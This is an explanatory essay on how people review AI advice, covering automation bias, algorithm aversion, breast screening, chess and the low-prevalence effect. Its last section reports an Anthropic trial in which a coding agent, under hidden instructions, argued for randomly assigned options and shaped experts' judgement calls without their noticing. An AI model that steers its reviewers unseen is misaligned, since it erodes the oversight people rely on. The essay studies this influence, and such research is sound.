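Doctors' knowledge can still add something to a strong AI. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, researchers merged the diagnoses of physicians and language models for more than 2,000 written cases. The mixed groups were more accurate than individual physicians or models, and more accurate than groups of only physicians or only models. Merging diagnoses this way keeps the physicians' mistakes independent of the models'.

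### Counting the same evidence twice

The CheXpert experiment, in which radiologists gained nothing on average from an AI's predictions, shows how people can have something to add to an AI's judgement but fail to add it. For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) paid 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays. They varied whether the radiologists saw the AI's estimated probability of disease and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the study measured accuracy by closeness to the combined opinion of five highly experienced specialists.

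The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The radiologists did have useful information that the AI lacked, since access to the clinical history brought their assessments 4% closer to the specialists' view. Seeing the AI's predictions moved their estimates 18% closer to those predictions. Their accuracy improved when the AI predicted with high confidence that a condition was absent, but fell when its prediction was uncertain, and the two effects cancelled out.

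Part of the explanation is that the radiologists gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved, which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect. But this alone could not have made anyone less accurate, because an adjustment in the right direction helps even if it is too small. The harm came from the radiologists treating the AI's prediction as independent evidence, when it was based on the same X-ray they were reading.

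Suppose one patient in five has a certain condition, so the odds are 1 to 4, and a faint shadow on the X-ray multiplies the odds by four. A radiologist who notices the shadow puts the chance of disease at 50%. The AI also reports 50%, based on the same shadow, so its report adds no new information and the radiologist should stay at 50%. If the radiologist treats the report as independent evidence, they multiply the odds by four again and arrive at 80%. Giving the report a quarter of its normal weight reduces the error but still leaves the radiologist at 59%.

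In the experiment, radiologists who saw an AI prediction between 20% and 60% raised their own estimates on average, although a correct calculation would have lowered them. Correctly combining the radiologists' information with the AI's would have given more accurate results than 86% of the radiologists achieved, while the AI alone was more accurate than 78% of them. Using both could therefore have improved accuracy modestly, but the radiologists' mistakes cancelled this gain. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless training can correct these mistakes, most cases should go either to a radiologist or to the AI, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's answer. Results varied among the radiologists, and 48% improved with the AI.

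Agreement between an agent's draft and an earlier report is very weak evidence that the draft is right if both relied on the same faulty records. For example, an analyst may feel doubly sure of a draft about a clinic because it matches last year's report, even though both came from patient records that wrongly merged two clinics.

The pathology experts whom Rosbach and colleagues tested also became more accurate with AI by one measure, but less accurate by another. When they could see the AI's estimate, their average error in judging the percentage of tumour cells fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points, or from 15.3 to 12.2 when they had ten seconds per image. However, direct DNA sequencing requires at least 25% tumour cells, so for that purpose it matters most whether an estimate falls on the correct side of 25%. In 67 of the 560 aided estimates, an expert switched to the AI's side of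 that threshold. Of these switches, 29 corrected a wrong answer and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Rosbach and colleagues report those 38, or 7% of the aided estimates, as automation bias.

The AI in this experiment made substantial errors on about half the images. The experts were generally reluctant to accept advice that contradicted their first estimate, whether or not it was correct. This probably preserved some correct answers, but with a more accurate AI, like the one in the radiology experiment, it would have made them reject many correct answers.

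### Rejecting advice that is right

In the formula, under-reliance means a high f. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named one form of it in their 2015 paper "Algorithm Aversion". Participants chose whether to stake their pay on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, for example about how well business students would do on their course. Those who had seen the model make forecasts, and therefore mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform the person. A reviewer who reacts this way will override more right answers after each visible error, although a single error is weak evidence about the accuracy of an AI that is right 95% of the time.

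The aversion is not universal. Rosbach and colleagues cite experiments in which people gave algorithmic advice an average weight of about 0.45, more than the 0.3 typical for advice in general. But people also under-rely on AI when relying on it would save them work. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, gave online fact-checkers an AI's estimate of the probability that a statement was true. The fact-checkers put in less effort when the AI was confident, as a complacent reviewer would, but still gave its prediction too little weight. Moehring told an interviewer, in Krass (2025), *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them*, that when the AI was very confident the fact-checkers did worse than it would have done alone, and that they sometimes overrode it even when it was 95% confident. The main cause was overconfidence in their own knowledge.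 Because they deferred too little as well as checking too little, encouraging them to rely less on the AI would have addressed the wrong problem.

Some overrides that look like mistakes are disagreements about the goal. Virginia gave its judges a score predicting which people convicted of nonviolent felonies were likely to reoffend. "Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans" (2024), by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, found that judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. One reason was that judges were systematically lenient towards young defendants, whose risk of reoffending is high. These overrides lowered the judges' performance if the only purpose of a sentence is to prevent crime. But courts have long given young people lighter sentences because they consider them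 less to blame, and a score that predicts reoffending does not measure blame. Counting these overrides towards f assumes that prediction is all that matters.

A risk score may also be less accurate than the person using it. In a trial with US judges setting bail, Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues found that a risk score did not make the judges' decisions more accurate, and that replacing the judges with the score would have made the decisions less accurate.

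Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, found that the same people can treat a machine's advice differently depending on which way it errs. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's exercise already marked 5 out of 10, and told them, at random, that the mark came from a colleague or from an AI. A list showed which of the five answers were correct, so the teachers could work out the fair mark, which was 8 for some and 2 for others. The teachers then gave their own marks.

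When a mark of 5 was too harsh, teachers ended up further from the fair mark if they believed an AI had given it. The average gap was 1.58 points, compared with 1.38 when the mark came from a colleague. After adjusting for the teachers' characteristics, the difference was 0.30 points, or 22%. When 5 was too generous, the label made no statistically significant difference. The AI label therefore produced over-reliance when the mark was too harsh, rather than a general aversion to AI.

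The reason is less certain than the effect. Goulas and colleagues attribute over half of the effect to the teachers' belief that the AI was competent, but they also report that teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both situations. The teachers gave these ratings after marking, so they may have been partly justifying what they had just done. A health authority might still check whether its analysts accept an agent's recommendation to cut a service more readily than its recommendation to keep one, because an overall override rate would hide the difference.

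### Breast screening

The best field evidence for dividing work between AI and people comes from a Swedish trial called MASAI, which involved more than 105,000 women. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram, which is standard practice in much of Europe. In the other group, an AI first scored each mammogram for cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 9 or lower, and two read those scoring 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk images. Radiologists still decided whom to call back for further tests.

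Screening with the AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the comparison group, and the radiologists did 44% fewer readings. False alarms were about equally common, affecting 1.5% of women in the AI group and 1.4% in the comparison group.

Finding more cancers is not necessarily good, because some would never have caused harm. Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due, are a more informative measure. Kristina Lång's team published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 1.76 without it. The team showed, as it had set out to, that screening with AI was not appreciably worse, but the 12% reduction could be due to chance. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with the AI and 73.8% without it. Specificity, the share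 of healthy women it correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

Several features of MASAI may explain why it went better than the radiology experiment. The AI mainly directed the radiologists' attention, so one radiologist still read the images with low scores and two read those with high scores. Screening radiologists also learn from biopsies whether the women they called back had cancer, and most of the laboratory studies lacked this kind of feedback.

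The MASAI trial compared radiologists using AI with radiologists working without it. No group had its mammograms read by the AI alone, so the trial cannot show whether the radiologists raised or lowered the AI's accuracy, or by how much. In the terms of the 2024 review, the trial is strong evidence that radiologists do better with AI than without it, but it does not test whether the combination beats the better of the two working alone. Improving on radiologists alone may be enough for a screening programme that has too few of them.

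### Chess

In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's computer Deep Blue, the world chess champion Garry Kasparov played a match in which both players could consult a computer. In 2005, an online chess tournament allowed any combination of people and computers. Two American amateurs using three ordinary computers won, beating grandmasters who also used computers. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a computer and a good process could beat either a strong computer alone or a strong player with a computer and a worse process.

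This became a popular argument for keeping people involved. The amateurs were skilled largely at noticing when their chess programs recommended different moves and knowing which program to trust, so in the formula they had a high d and a low f. As late as 2014, mixed teams still won more games than unaided programs in one large online tournament.

Chess programs then improved until people had almost no mistakes left to correct. Tournaments of this kind became rare, so it is hard to say exactly when human input stopped helping. Today, someone who overrides a leading program's move is much more likely to choose a worse move than a better one. In top-level correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use any program, nearly every game ends in a draw.

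Chess is an unusually favourable case for the machine because everything relevant is on the board, so a person has no context to add, and nobody disputes what counts as winning. By contrast, the analyst may know about the senior nurse who left in March, and the authority still has to decide what an avoided readmission is worth. But neither of these helps the analyst spot an arithmetical slip in the agent's draft, and on that task the analyst could soon have as little to add as a chess player working with a chess program.

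## Accepting wrong recommendations

Analysts who override too much reject correct findings, but the more familiar failure is accepting a wrong one. Suppose again that the agent has merged the records of two clinics and reported an 8% fall in readmissions that never happened. The analyst receives a finished, fluent answer and so sees less need to look for one. Checking it would mean going back to the records, while signing off takes a few seconds. Reading a coherent account of how the clinic achieved the fall also makes the analyst more confident in the result, even though nobody has rechecked the records.

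Researchers have studied this sequence by planting errors in AI advice, and participants went wrong at different points in it. Some stopped asking whether they knew enough to answer. Others accepted an answer they could have checked in seconds, or reached the right answer themselves and then abandoned it for the AI's wrong one.

### Deciding whether one knows enough

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Each participant got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. A randomly chosen group could also ask a language model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers had picked details that online texts hardly mention, so the model's answers were almost always wrong.

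Without AI, people declined to answer 36% of the questions in the first experiment and 44% in a repeat of it. With AI available, they declined only 6% and 3%. Across the experiments, when no money was at stake, people without AI got 27.5% of the questions right and people with it got 9.2%. The AI must therefore have replaced some right answers that people would have given on their own, as well as leading them to answer questions they would have declined. In one experiment, average confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it.

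In three of the experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. Under that rule, answering pays only if the answer is more likely right than wrong. Yet in the first of the three, paid participants with AI declined just 2% of the questions and got 17% right, so they got about 81% wrong and lost an average of 6 cents per question. Those without AI lost about 1 cent. Confidence was also nearly twice as high with AI (73.5) as without it (37.7).

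The money helped somewhat. In that experiment, it raised accuracy among people with AI from 10% to 17%, and they asked for advice on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4. In the other two experiments, the researchers repeated the payment rule at every question. People with AI then declined 7–8% of questions instead of 1–2%, but people without AI declined about 40% under the same rule. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as an agent's draft does on an analyst's screen, and the results were much the same.

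Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation cannot explain this, because the advice was so bad. It strictly meets the definition of automation bias, since the advice deserved almost no weight. But the participants had no way of knowing that. Someone whose chatbot usually answers such questions correctly has some reason to trust this one, and newer models that the researchers tried on the same questions were often right on all but the hardest. Nobody has yet tested whether "I don't know" answers decline as much when the AI is usually correct. If they do, much of that decline would be an improvement.

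Some questions can't be answered from the available evidence, however good the AI is. An analyst deciding whether a clinic works may find that the records are too thin to tell, and the health authority needs to know that. The analyst may be less likely to report this after starting from an AI draft that already contains a figure.

### Checks that take seconds and checks that take hours

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used puzzles whose answers are easy to check, so the difficulty of checking does little to explain why people might skip it. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents. Simple addition exposes the mistake, because if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

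Participants could consult OpenAI's GPT-4o on each of seven such puzzles. Hidden instructions made the model give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation in both cases. In the first experiment, with 359 people, those with access to the model consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its advice 93% of the time if it was right and 80% of the time if it was wrong. People without AI solved 46% of the puzzles. Those with AI solved 71% when the model was set to answer correctly and 31.5% when it was set to answer wrongly, including puzzles on which they never consulted it. About half of the model's answers were wrong, yet average confidence was 77% with AI and 65% without. Confidence was not measurably lower among people who had faced more wrong answers.

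Shaw and Nave define cognitive surrender as adopting an AI's answer as one's own without evaluating it. They distinguish it from using a calculator, where the person hands over one task but keeps control of the reasoning. They accept that surrender can be sensible when the AI is better at the task.

The 80% figure overstates how many people the AI misled. Its wrong answers were the ones people tend to think of themselves, and people working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong. Someone who had already settled on 10 cents and then saw the AI agree would count as following its advice. The fall in correct answers from 46% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm, and it is still large for puzzles that take so little time to check.

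A second experiment also suggests that effort was not the main obstacle. If it had been, a tight deadline should have made people follow wrong advice more often. With 30 seconds per puzzle, they followed it on 72% of the puzzles where they consulted the model, compared with 75% without a limit. Once people have an answer, they seem to feel no need to check it, so they don't consider how much effort checking would take.

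In a third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the wrong advice, compared with 20% among the other participants, and accepted 92% of the right advice, compared with 88%. They were better at telling good advice from bad. Because they received both the payment and the feedback, the experiment cannot show which of the two mattered. Analysts also seldom get this kind of feedback.

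Each participant also attempted one puzzle without AI. Those with payment and feedback got it right 64% of the time but solved only 45.5% of the puzzles on which the AI was wrong, a difference of about 19 points. For the others, the figures were 42% and 31%, a difference of about 12 points. One puzzle per person is a rough baseline, but on this measure, payment and feedback made people more accurate in general without making wrong advice less harmful.

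Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, points out that checking an open-ended diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one independently. But a doctor can check a box that an AI has drawn on a scan by looking inside it.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues report a 2025 randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis in Pakistan. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to instruct them and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using conventional resources and, if they wished, recommendations from GPT-4o. Half could see the model's original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six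 recommendations.

Other physicians, who did not know which group each answer came from, scored the quality of the reasoning. The average score was 84.9% in the group given the original advice and 73.3% in the group given advice with errors, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Only half of the second group's cases contained errors, so if scores on the rest were unaffected, the loss on the cases with errors must have averaged about 28 points. The leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

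The physicians had time, other sources and training in critical evaluation, so their failure was in checking the recommendations. According to a summary in NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the model, so the errors do not seem to have deterred many people from using it. The trial cannot show how much the training helped, because no untrained physicians took part. Sánchez concludes only that the training was not enough to prevent the effect.

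### Whether any wrong advice would do the same

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected that any wrong information would have this effect. A physician who receives a false laboratory result or bad advice from a senior colleague will also reason less well, and nobody would call that automation bias. The trial cannot rule this out, because both groups received advice from the same AI.

A third group could test whether people did worse because the advice came from a machine or only because it was wrong. Its members would read the same recommendations, with the same errors, but believe that a human specialist had written them. The trial would have measured the ordinary effect of bad advice if they did as badly as the people who knew the advice came from a machine, but if they did better, the difference would be due to the source.

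The physician study would also be more informative with a group that received no advice. The 14-point gap is between physicians who received good advice and physicians who received partly bad advice, so it combines the harm done by the errors with the loss of the help that correct advice would have given. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, the equivalent gap was about 40 points, and only 14 of those were a loss compared with having no AI.

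Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, had already made a similar comparison with physicians reading chest X-rays. The physicians received identical advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. Wrong advice reduced their accuracy to a similar extent under both labels, which supports the objection. The specialists rated the advice as poorer when it carried the AI label, but this did not protect them when the advice was wrong.

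The label does sometimes matter. In a follow-up with the same materials, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, physicians received only correct advice and were more accurate when they thought it came from an AI. The Greek teachers who checked a colleague's or an AI's marks also strayed further from the fair mark when they thought a harsh mark came from an AI.

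All of these experiments kept the advice the same and changed only its stated source. In practice, AI advice also comes faster and more often than a colleague's. An agent that drafts every finding has more chances to mislead an analyst than a colleague who offers an opinion once a month, even if each wrong opinion is equally persuasive. The objection therefore matters more for choosing a remedy than for estimating the size of the problem. If people accept bad advice from any source, teaching them to test whatever advice they receive may help more than teaching them how language models go wrong.

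### Reaching an answer and giving it up

An obvious precaution is to make people record their own answer before they see the AI's. This is a simple form of cognitive forcing, or making people think before they can accept AI advice. It ensures that they have examined the evidence, so if they still follow wrong advice, the failure must have happened after they examined it.

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested 18 final-year medical students and 30 practising physicians. The participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, in four blocks of ten. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but had set its advice to be right 90% of the time in the first block, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and never in the fourth. In the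 last block, they also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong. Half of the participants saw the AI's recommendation before classifying each sound. The other half classified the sound themselves, saw the recommendation and could then change their answer.

Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Afterwards, only 12.5% of participants mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 37.5% reported a decline.

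Answering first did not help. In the last block, people who answered before seeing the AI's advice got 52% right, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. The researchers had predicted the opposite. With 24 people in each group and ten sounds in a block, the size of the gap is uncertain. The first group's initial answers stayed about as accurate throughout, even in the last block, where they were based on the same mismatched sounds and pictures, so people would have done better to keep those answers. They were also no more likely than the other group to notice the decline.

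Their willingness to give way is easier to understand given what the researchers had told them. Suppose a doctor working alone judges heart sounds correctly about 80% of the time, an AI does so about 96% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. When the two disagree, the AI is right six times in seven, so the doctor is justified in deferring to it. If the AI's accuracy has fallen to 50%, the doctor is right in four out of five disagreements and should not defer. Doctors can't tell which situation they are in unless they notice that the AI's accuracy has changed.

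In principle, how often a doctor disagreed with the AI could reveal how accurate the AI was. On the same assumptions, they would disagree on about two sounds in ten when the AI was 96% accurate, five in ten when it was 50% accurate and eight in ten when it was always wrong. But nobody told the doctors which answers were right, and without feedback, frequent disagreement could equally mean that the doctor was doing badly. Many seem to have read it that way. In the group that answered before seeing the AI's answer, doctors' confidence in their own initial answers dropped sooner than their trust in the AI, although those answers had not become less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led doctors to question their own judgement before the AI's.

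The pathology experts in Rosbach and colleagues' study also made their own estimates before seeing the AI's, but they were reluctant to change them even when the AI was right. People may therefore hold to a recorded first answer in one setting and easily abandon it in another.

### What expertise protects against

Experience made no difference in the heart-sound experiment, but it helped radiologists reading mammograms. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions reduced the share of correct ratings from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, from 81% to 25% among moderately experienced ones and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

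The three groups were almost equally accurate when the advice was correct, so experience mattered mainly when it was wrong. Experts have more knowledge with which to contradict a bad suggestion, but even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the mammograms with wrong advice right.

Expertise is less useful when the AI fails to flag a problem, because there is no wrong statement to recognise. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez also reviews, ten readers from the British breast-screening programme examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. In cases where the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without prompts to 39% with them. In these omission errors, the failure occurred while readers were searching for cancer. The study was small, and its test set contained an unusually large number of AI errors.

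Very skilled people can even lose more than others in this way. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes research in which 50 professional mammogram readers worked with and without a computer aid. The six most skilled found fewer of the difficult cancers with the aid than without it. They may have had the most to lose, since only a very good reader would have found a cancer too subtle for the aid.

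Expertise also does not make people aware that something has influenced them. Requarth cites an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices. The agents' valuations shifted towards those prices as much as the students' did. The students admitted the listed price had affected them, while the agents mostly insisted they had relied on the property and their professional judgement. Knowing about AI may not help either. When people used ChatGPT to answer questions from a law school admission test, those who knew more about AI were more confident in their results but worse at judging how well they had done.

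Confidence can also lead experts to reject correct advice. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* reports that examiners disregarded correct AI advice in nearly 16% of cases in a study of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer. Experienced examiners were more likely than others to change to a wrong decision despite correct advice, and they stayed more confident whether or not the AI was accurate. A department that has its most senior analyst review an agent's work may therefore catch more of the agent's errors but also reject more of its correct answers.

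General reasoning ability seems to make people somewhat less likely to accept wrong advice. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed wrong advice less often, while people who trusted AI more followed wrong advice more often. In the second experiment, trust still predicted who followed the advice, but intelligence did not.

### Why rare errors may be harder to catch

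In most of these experiments the AI was wrong far more often than a health authority would tolerate. On average, half of its advice was wrong in the puzzle and heart-sound experiments. In the main part of Dratsch's experiment 30% was wrong, and in the film questions nearly all of it was. In Qazi's trial, the physicians who were given AI errors got them in half of their cases. The AI's accuracy in the heart-sound experiment also fell unusually abruptly, from 90% to zero within 40 recordings, whereas a real system might get worse slowly or only for some patients.

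A high share of wrong suggestions inflates the total damage. In Dratsch's study, wrong suggestions lowered inexperienced radiologists' accuracy by about 60 percentage points on the mammograms concerned. That amounts to 18 fewer correct ratings per 100 mammograms if 30% of suggestions are wrong, but fewer than one if 1% are wrong. At 1%, the help from the other 99 suggestions could easily make up for the loss.

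*Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of real errors, not planted ones, in automated readings of electrocardiograms. Clinicians accepted the computer's incorrect diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases, and in 10% the error led to unnecessary drug treatment.

People may be less likely to catch a particular error in practice than in the laboratory. Frequent or sudden errors give people reason to be suspicious, and research on visual search suggests that rare ones are harder to find even for people who are actively looking. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues asked people to find targets in images and varied how often a target was present. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of the targets when half of the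 images contained one, and 30% when only one in 100 did.

Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect. They have since found it in many kinds of search, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists trained radiologists and airport security staff among the people susceptible to it. Targets can be even rarer in these jobs. According to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, three or four women in every 1,000 screened in North America are likely to have breast cancer.

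An agent that is right 99% of the time makes errors about as rarely as Wolfe's rarest targets appeared. A reviewer who has read 200 sound drafts in a row will expect the next one to be sound too. An analyst who catches 30% of a mediocre AI's errors will therefore probably catch a smaller share of an excellent AI's errors. Fewer errors can still get through overall with the better AI, because it makes fewer of them. At Wolfe's miss rates, a reviewer of 100 drafts would miss 3.5 errors on average if half of the drafts were wrong, but only 0.3 if one in 100 was.

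The comparison with AI advice is an analogy, and it could understate or overstate how often people miss an AI's errors. Wolfe's participants knew what they were looking for, while an analyst does not know in advance whether the agent has merged two clinics, dropped a quarter's records or chosen the wrong model. But some errors in a report are glaring enough to stop even an inattentive reader. Settling the question would take an experiment in which the AI is wrong about once in 100 cases. To show each participant 20 errors, a researcher would need 2,000 cases per participant, which may help explain why experimenters plant so many errors.

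How to stop people missing rare errors depends on why they miss them. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) compares people searching for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials, and attributes most of the misses of rare targets to drifting attention. If the same applies to reviewing drafts, telling an analyst to take longer over each one would not help much, because their attention could also drift during the extra time.

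Wolfe's team tried making people respond more slowly and having two people search together, but neither improved detection. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one of the seven remedies the team tested worked, which was to insert short bursts of trials in which targets were common and people got feedback on their answers. People then found more of the rare targets but also raised more false alarms. For an analyst, that would mean questioning correct findings more often.

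## How AI settles judgement calls before the person decides

If an analyst notices that the agent merged two clinics, anyone who looks at the records will agree that it was a mistake. But many choices in an analysis have more than one reasonable answer. Suppose the authority will keep a clinic open only if it cuts readmissions by at least 3%. The clinic cut them by 4% if the analysis counts patients who return within 30 days, but by 2% if it counts those who return within 60 days. Both cut-offs are reasonable and the calculations are correct under either, but the choice decides whether the clinic closes. If the agent uses 30 days and says so halfway down its draft, a reviewer can check every figure and find nothing to correct.

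The usual ways of measuring human review don't work on judgement calls like this one, because they require a correct answer and neither cut-off is correct. Without a correct answer, one cannot calculate whether review raises accuracy, or identify commission errors, over-reliance or warranted deference. Even the term automation bias fits awkwardly, because it implies overestimating the AI's reliability, and reliability doesn't apply to a preference between two equally defensible options. An experiment that varies which option the AI favours can still test whether the AI's preference changes the person's choice. Observation alone cannot, since an analyst and an agent who both choose 30 days may have reached that choice independently.

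### The Anthropic trial

Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin ran a randomised trial of this kind at Anthropic, using the company's own coding agent, and reported it in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* in October 2026. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) introduces the trial as a test of the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter.

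The task concerned a fictional farming cooperative that offered its members a subsidised advisory service. The board wanted to know whether to extend the service to every farm or stop it. It required a rise in productivity of about 3–4% but did not say how to measure productivity. Fifty people with experience in causal inference, the statistical study of cause and effect, each acted as lead analyst. They received the same data and worked with Claude Code, typically for about an hour, then each submitted an estimate of the service's effect and a recommendation.

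Along the way they faced five decisions, each with two defensible options.

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Crop yield per unit of operating cost |
| Method of comparison | Compare how enrolled and other farms changed over time | Compare the two groups' productivity directly, adjusting for known differences |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms | All members' farms |
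| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Farms count in proportion to their production |
| Recommendation | Roll out the service | Discontinue it |

A farm that harvests more by buying more fertiliser raises its yield per hectare but may lower its yield per unit of cost. Comparing changes over time removes any lasting advantage the enrolled farms already had, but assumes that they and the other farms would otherwise have changed at the same pace. Comparing the two groups directly avoids that assumption but misleads if they differ in unrecorded ways. Weighting farms equally suits a board that cares about the typical farmer, while weighting them by production suits one that cares about the total harvest. According to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), each of the four analytical choices could move the estimate by several percentage points,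 enough to cross the board's threshold.

For every participant and every decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to make a strong but honest case for that option, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. Participants did not know about the coin flips. The flips were unrelated to the merits of the options, so if people's choices matched the favoured option more than half the time, the agent must have been the reason.

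On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time. They were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. The figures would be the same if the agent's preference determined 72% of the choices and the other 28% matched it half the time by chance.

The participants' accounts showed few signs of this. Afterwards they recalled most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When the researchers asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. People often repeat an argument they find convincing without naming its source, so the participants were not necessarily hiding the agent's role or forgetting it. But somebody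 reading their explanations could not have told how much the agent had contributed.

The German site KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) adds that no participant suspected that the researchers had assigned the agent's position. Those who followed the agent on every decision were as confident in their recommendation as everyone else. A Chinese report, IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), notes that how far people followed the agent did not reliably depend on their research experience, self-rated expertise, education or trust in AI. With only 50 participants, the trial could have missed a modest difference. Experience did help radiologists recognise and reject wrong suggestions about mammograms, but it may have helped the analysts less because the suggestions they received were reasonable.

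### From small choices to the recommendation

The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. Its preference for rolling out or discontinuing the service moved participants' recommendations by 17 points (p = 0.069). If the preference had no effect, a gap at least that large would appear about seven times in 100, which is above the usual cutoff of five in 100. The agent's preference also seemed to make people 23 points more likely to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate, but the evidence for this was weaker still (p = 0.110).

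The trial therefore gives no firm evidence that the agent talked people into recommendations their own numbers did not support. The agent may not have needed to, because it had already influenced those numbers. Using only the coin flips for the four analytical decisions, Herdagdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue the service. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. The researchers had not committed to this analysis in advance, so the 82% is less secure than the 86%. The analysis also leaves out anyone who recommended a compromise, such as another year's trial.

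A made-up version of the clinic decision shows how small choices can determine a large one. Suppose the analyst faces four judgement calls. The clinic's estimated effect is 1.5% if none of them favours the clinic, and each one that does adds a percentage point. With a threshold of 3%, the clinic stays open if at least two calls favour it. Suppose the analyst follows the agent 86% of the time on each call. If the agent recommends the clinic-friendly option on all four, the clinic meets the threshold 99% of the time. If it recommends the opposite option on all four, the clinic meets the threshold 10% of the time. The agent can have this effect without mentioning funding, and even an analyst who applies the 3% threshold scrupulously will deliver a recommendation that depends mostly on the agent's assumptions.

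### Who speaks first

On 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a position. KIberblick compares this to anchoring, the tendency for people's estimates to stay too close to the first figure they encounter, even an irrelevant one. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described anchoring in 1974. In their best-known demonstration, people watched a rigged wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. The manipulated listing prices that shifted estate agents' valuations were also anchors.

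Anchoring probably explains only part of the trial's result. The wheel gave people a number without reasons, while the agent gave them arguments. Also, when the agent disagreed with participants who had already taken a side, 60% switched, and disagreement made them 53 percentage points more likely to switch than agreement did. The 60% is more striking because those who spoke up early presumably had firmer views than the rest. This switching also fits the heart-sound experiment, in which doctors who had recorded their own answers gave them up for the AI's.

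On 39% of the decisions, participants neither took a side nor asked about alternatives, and Herdagdelen and colleagues suspect that many had not yet formed an opinion when the agent spoke. To separate the effect of the agent speaking first from the effect of its arguments, researchers would have to randomise both whether it speaks before the participant and whether it gives reasons.

### Persuasion or deference

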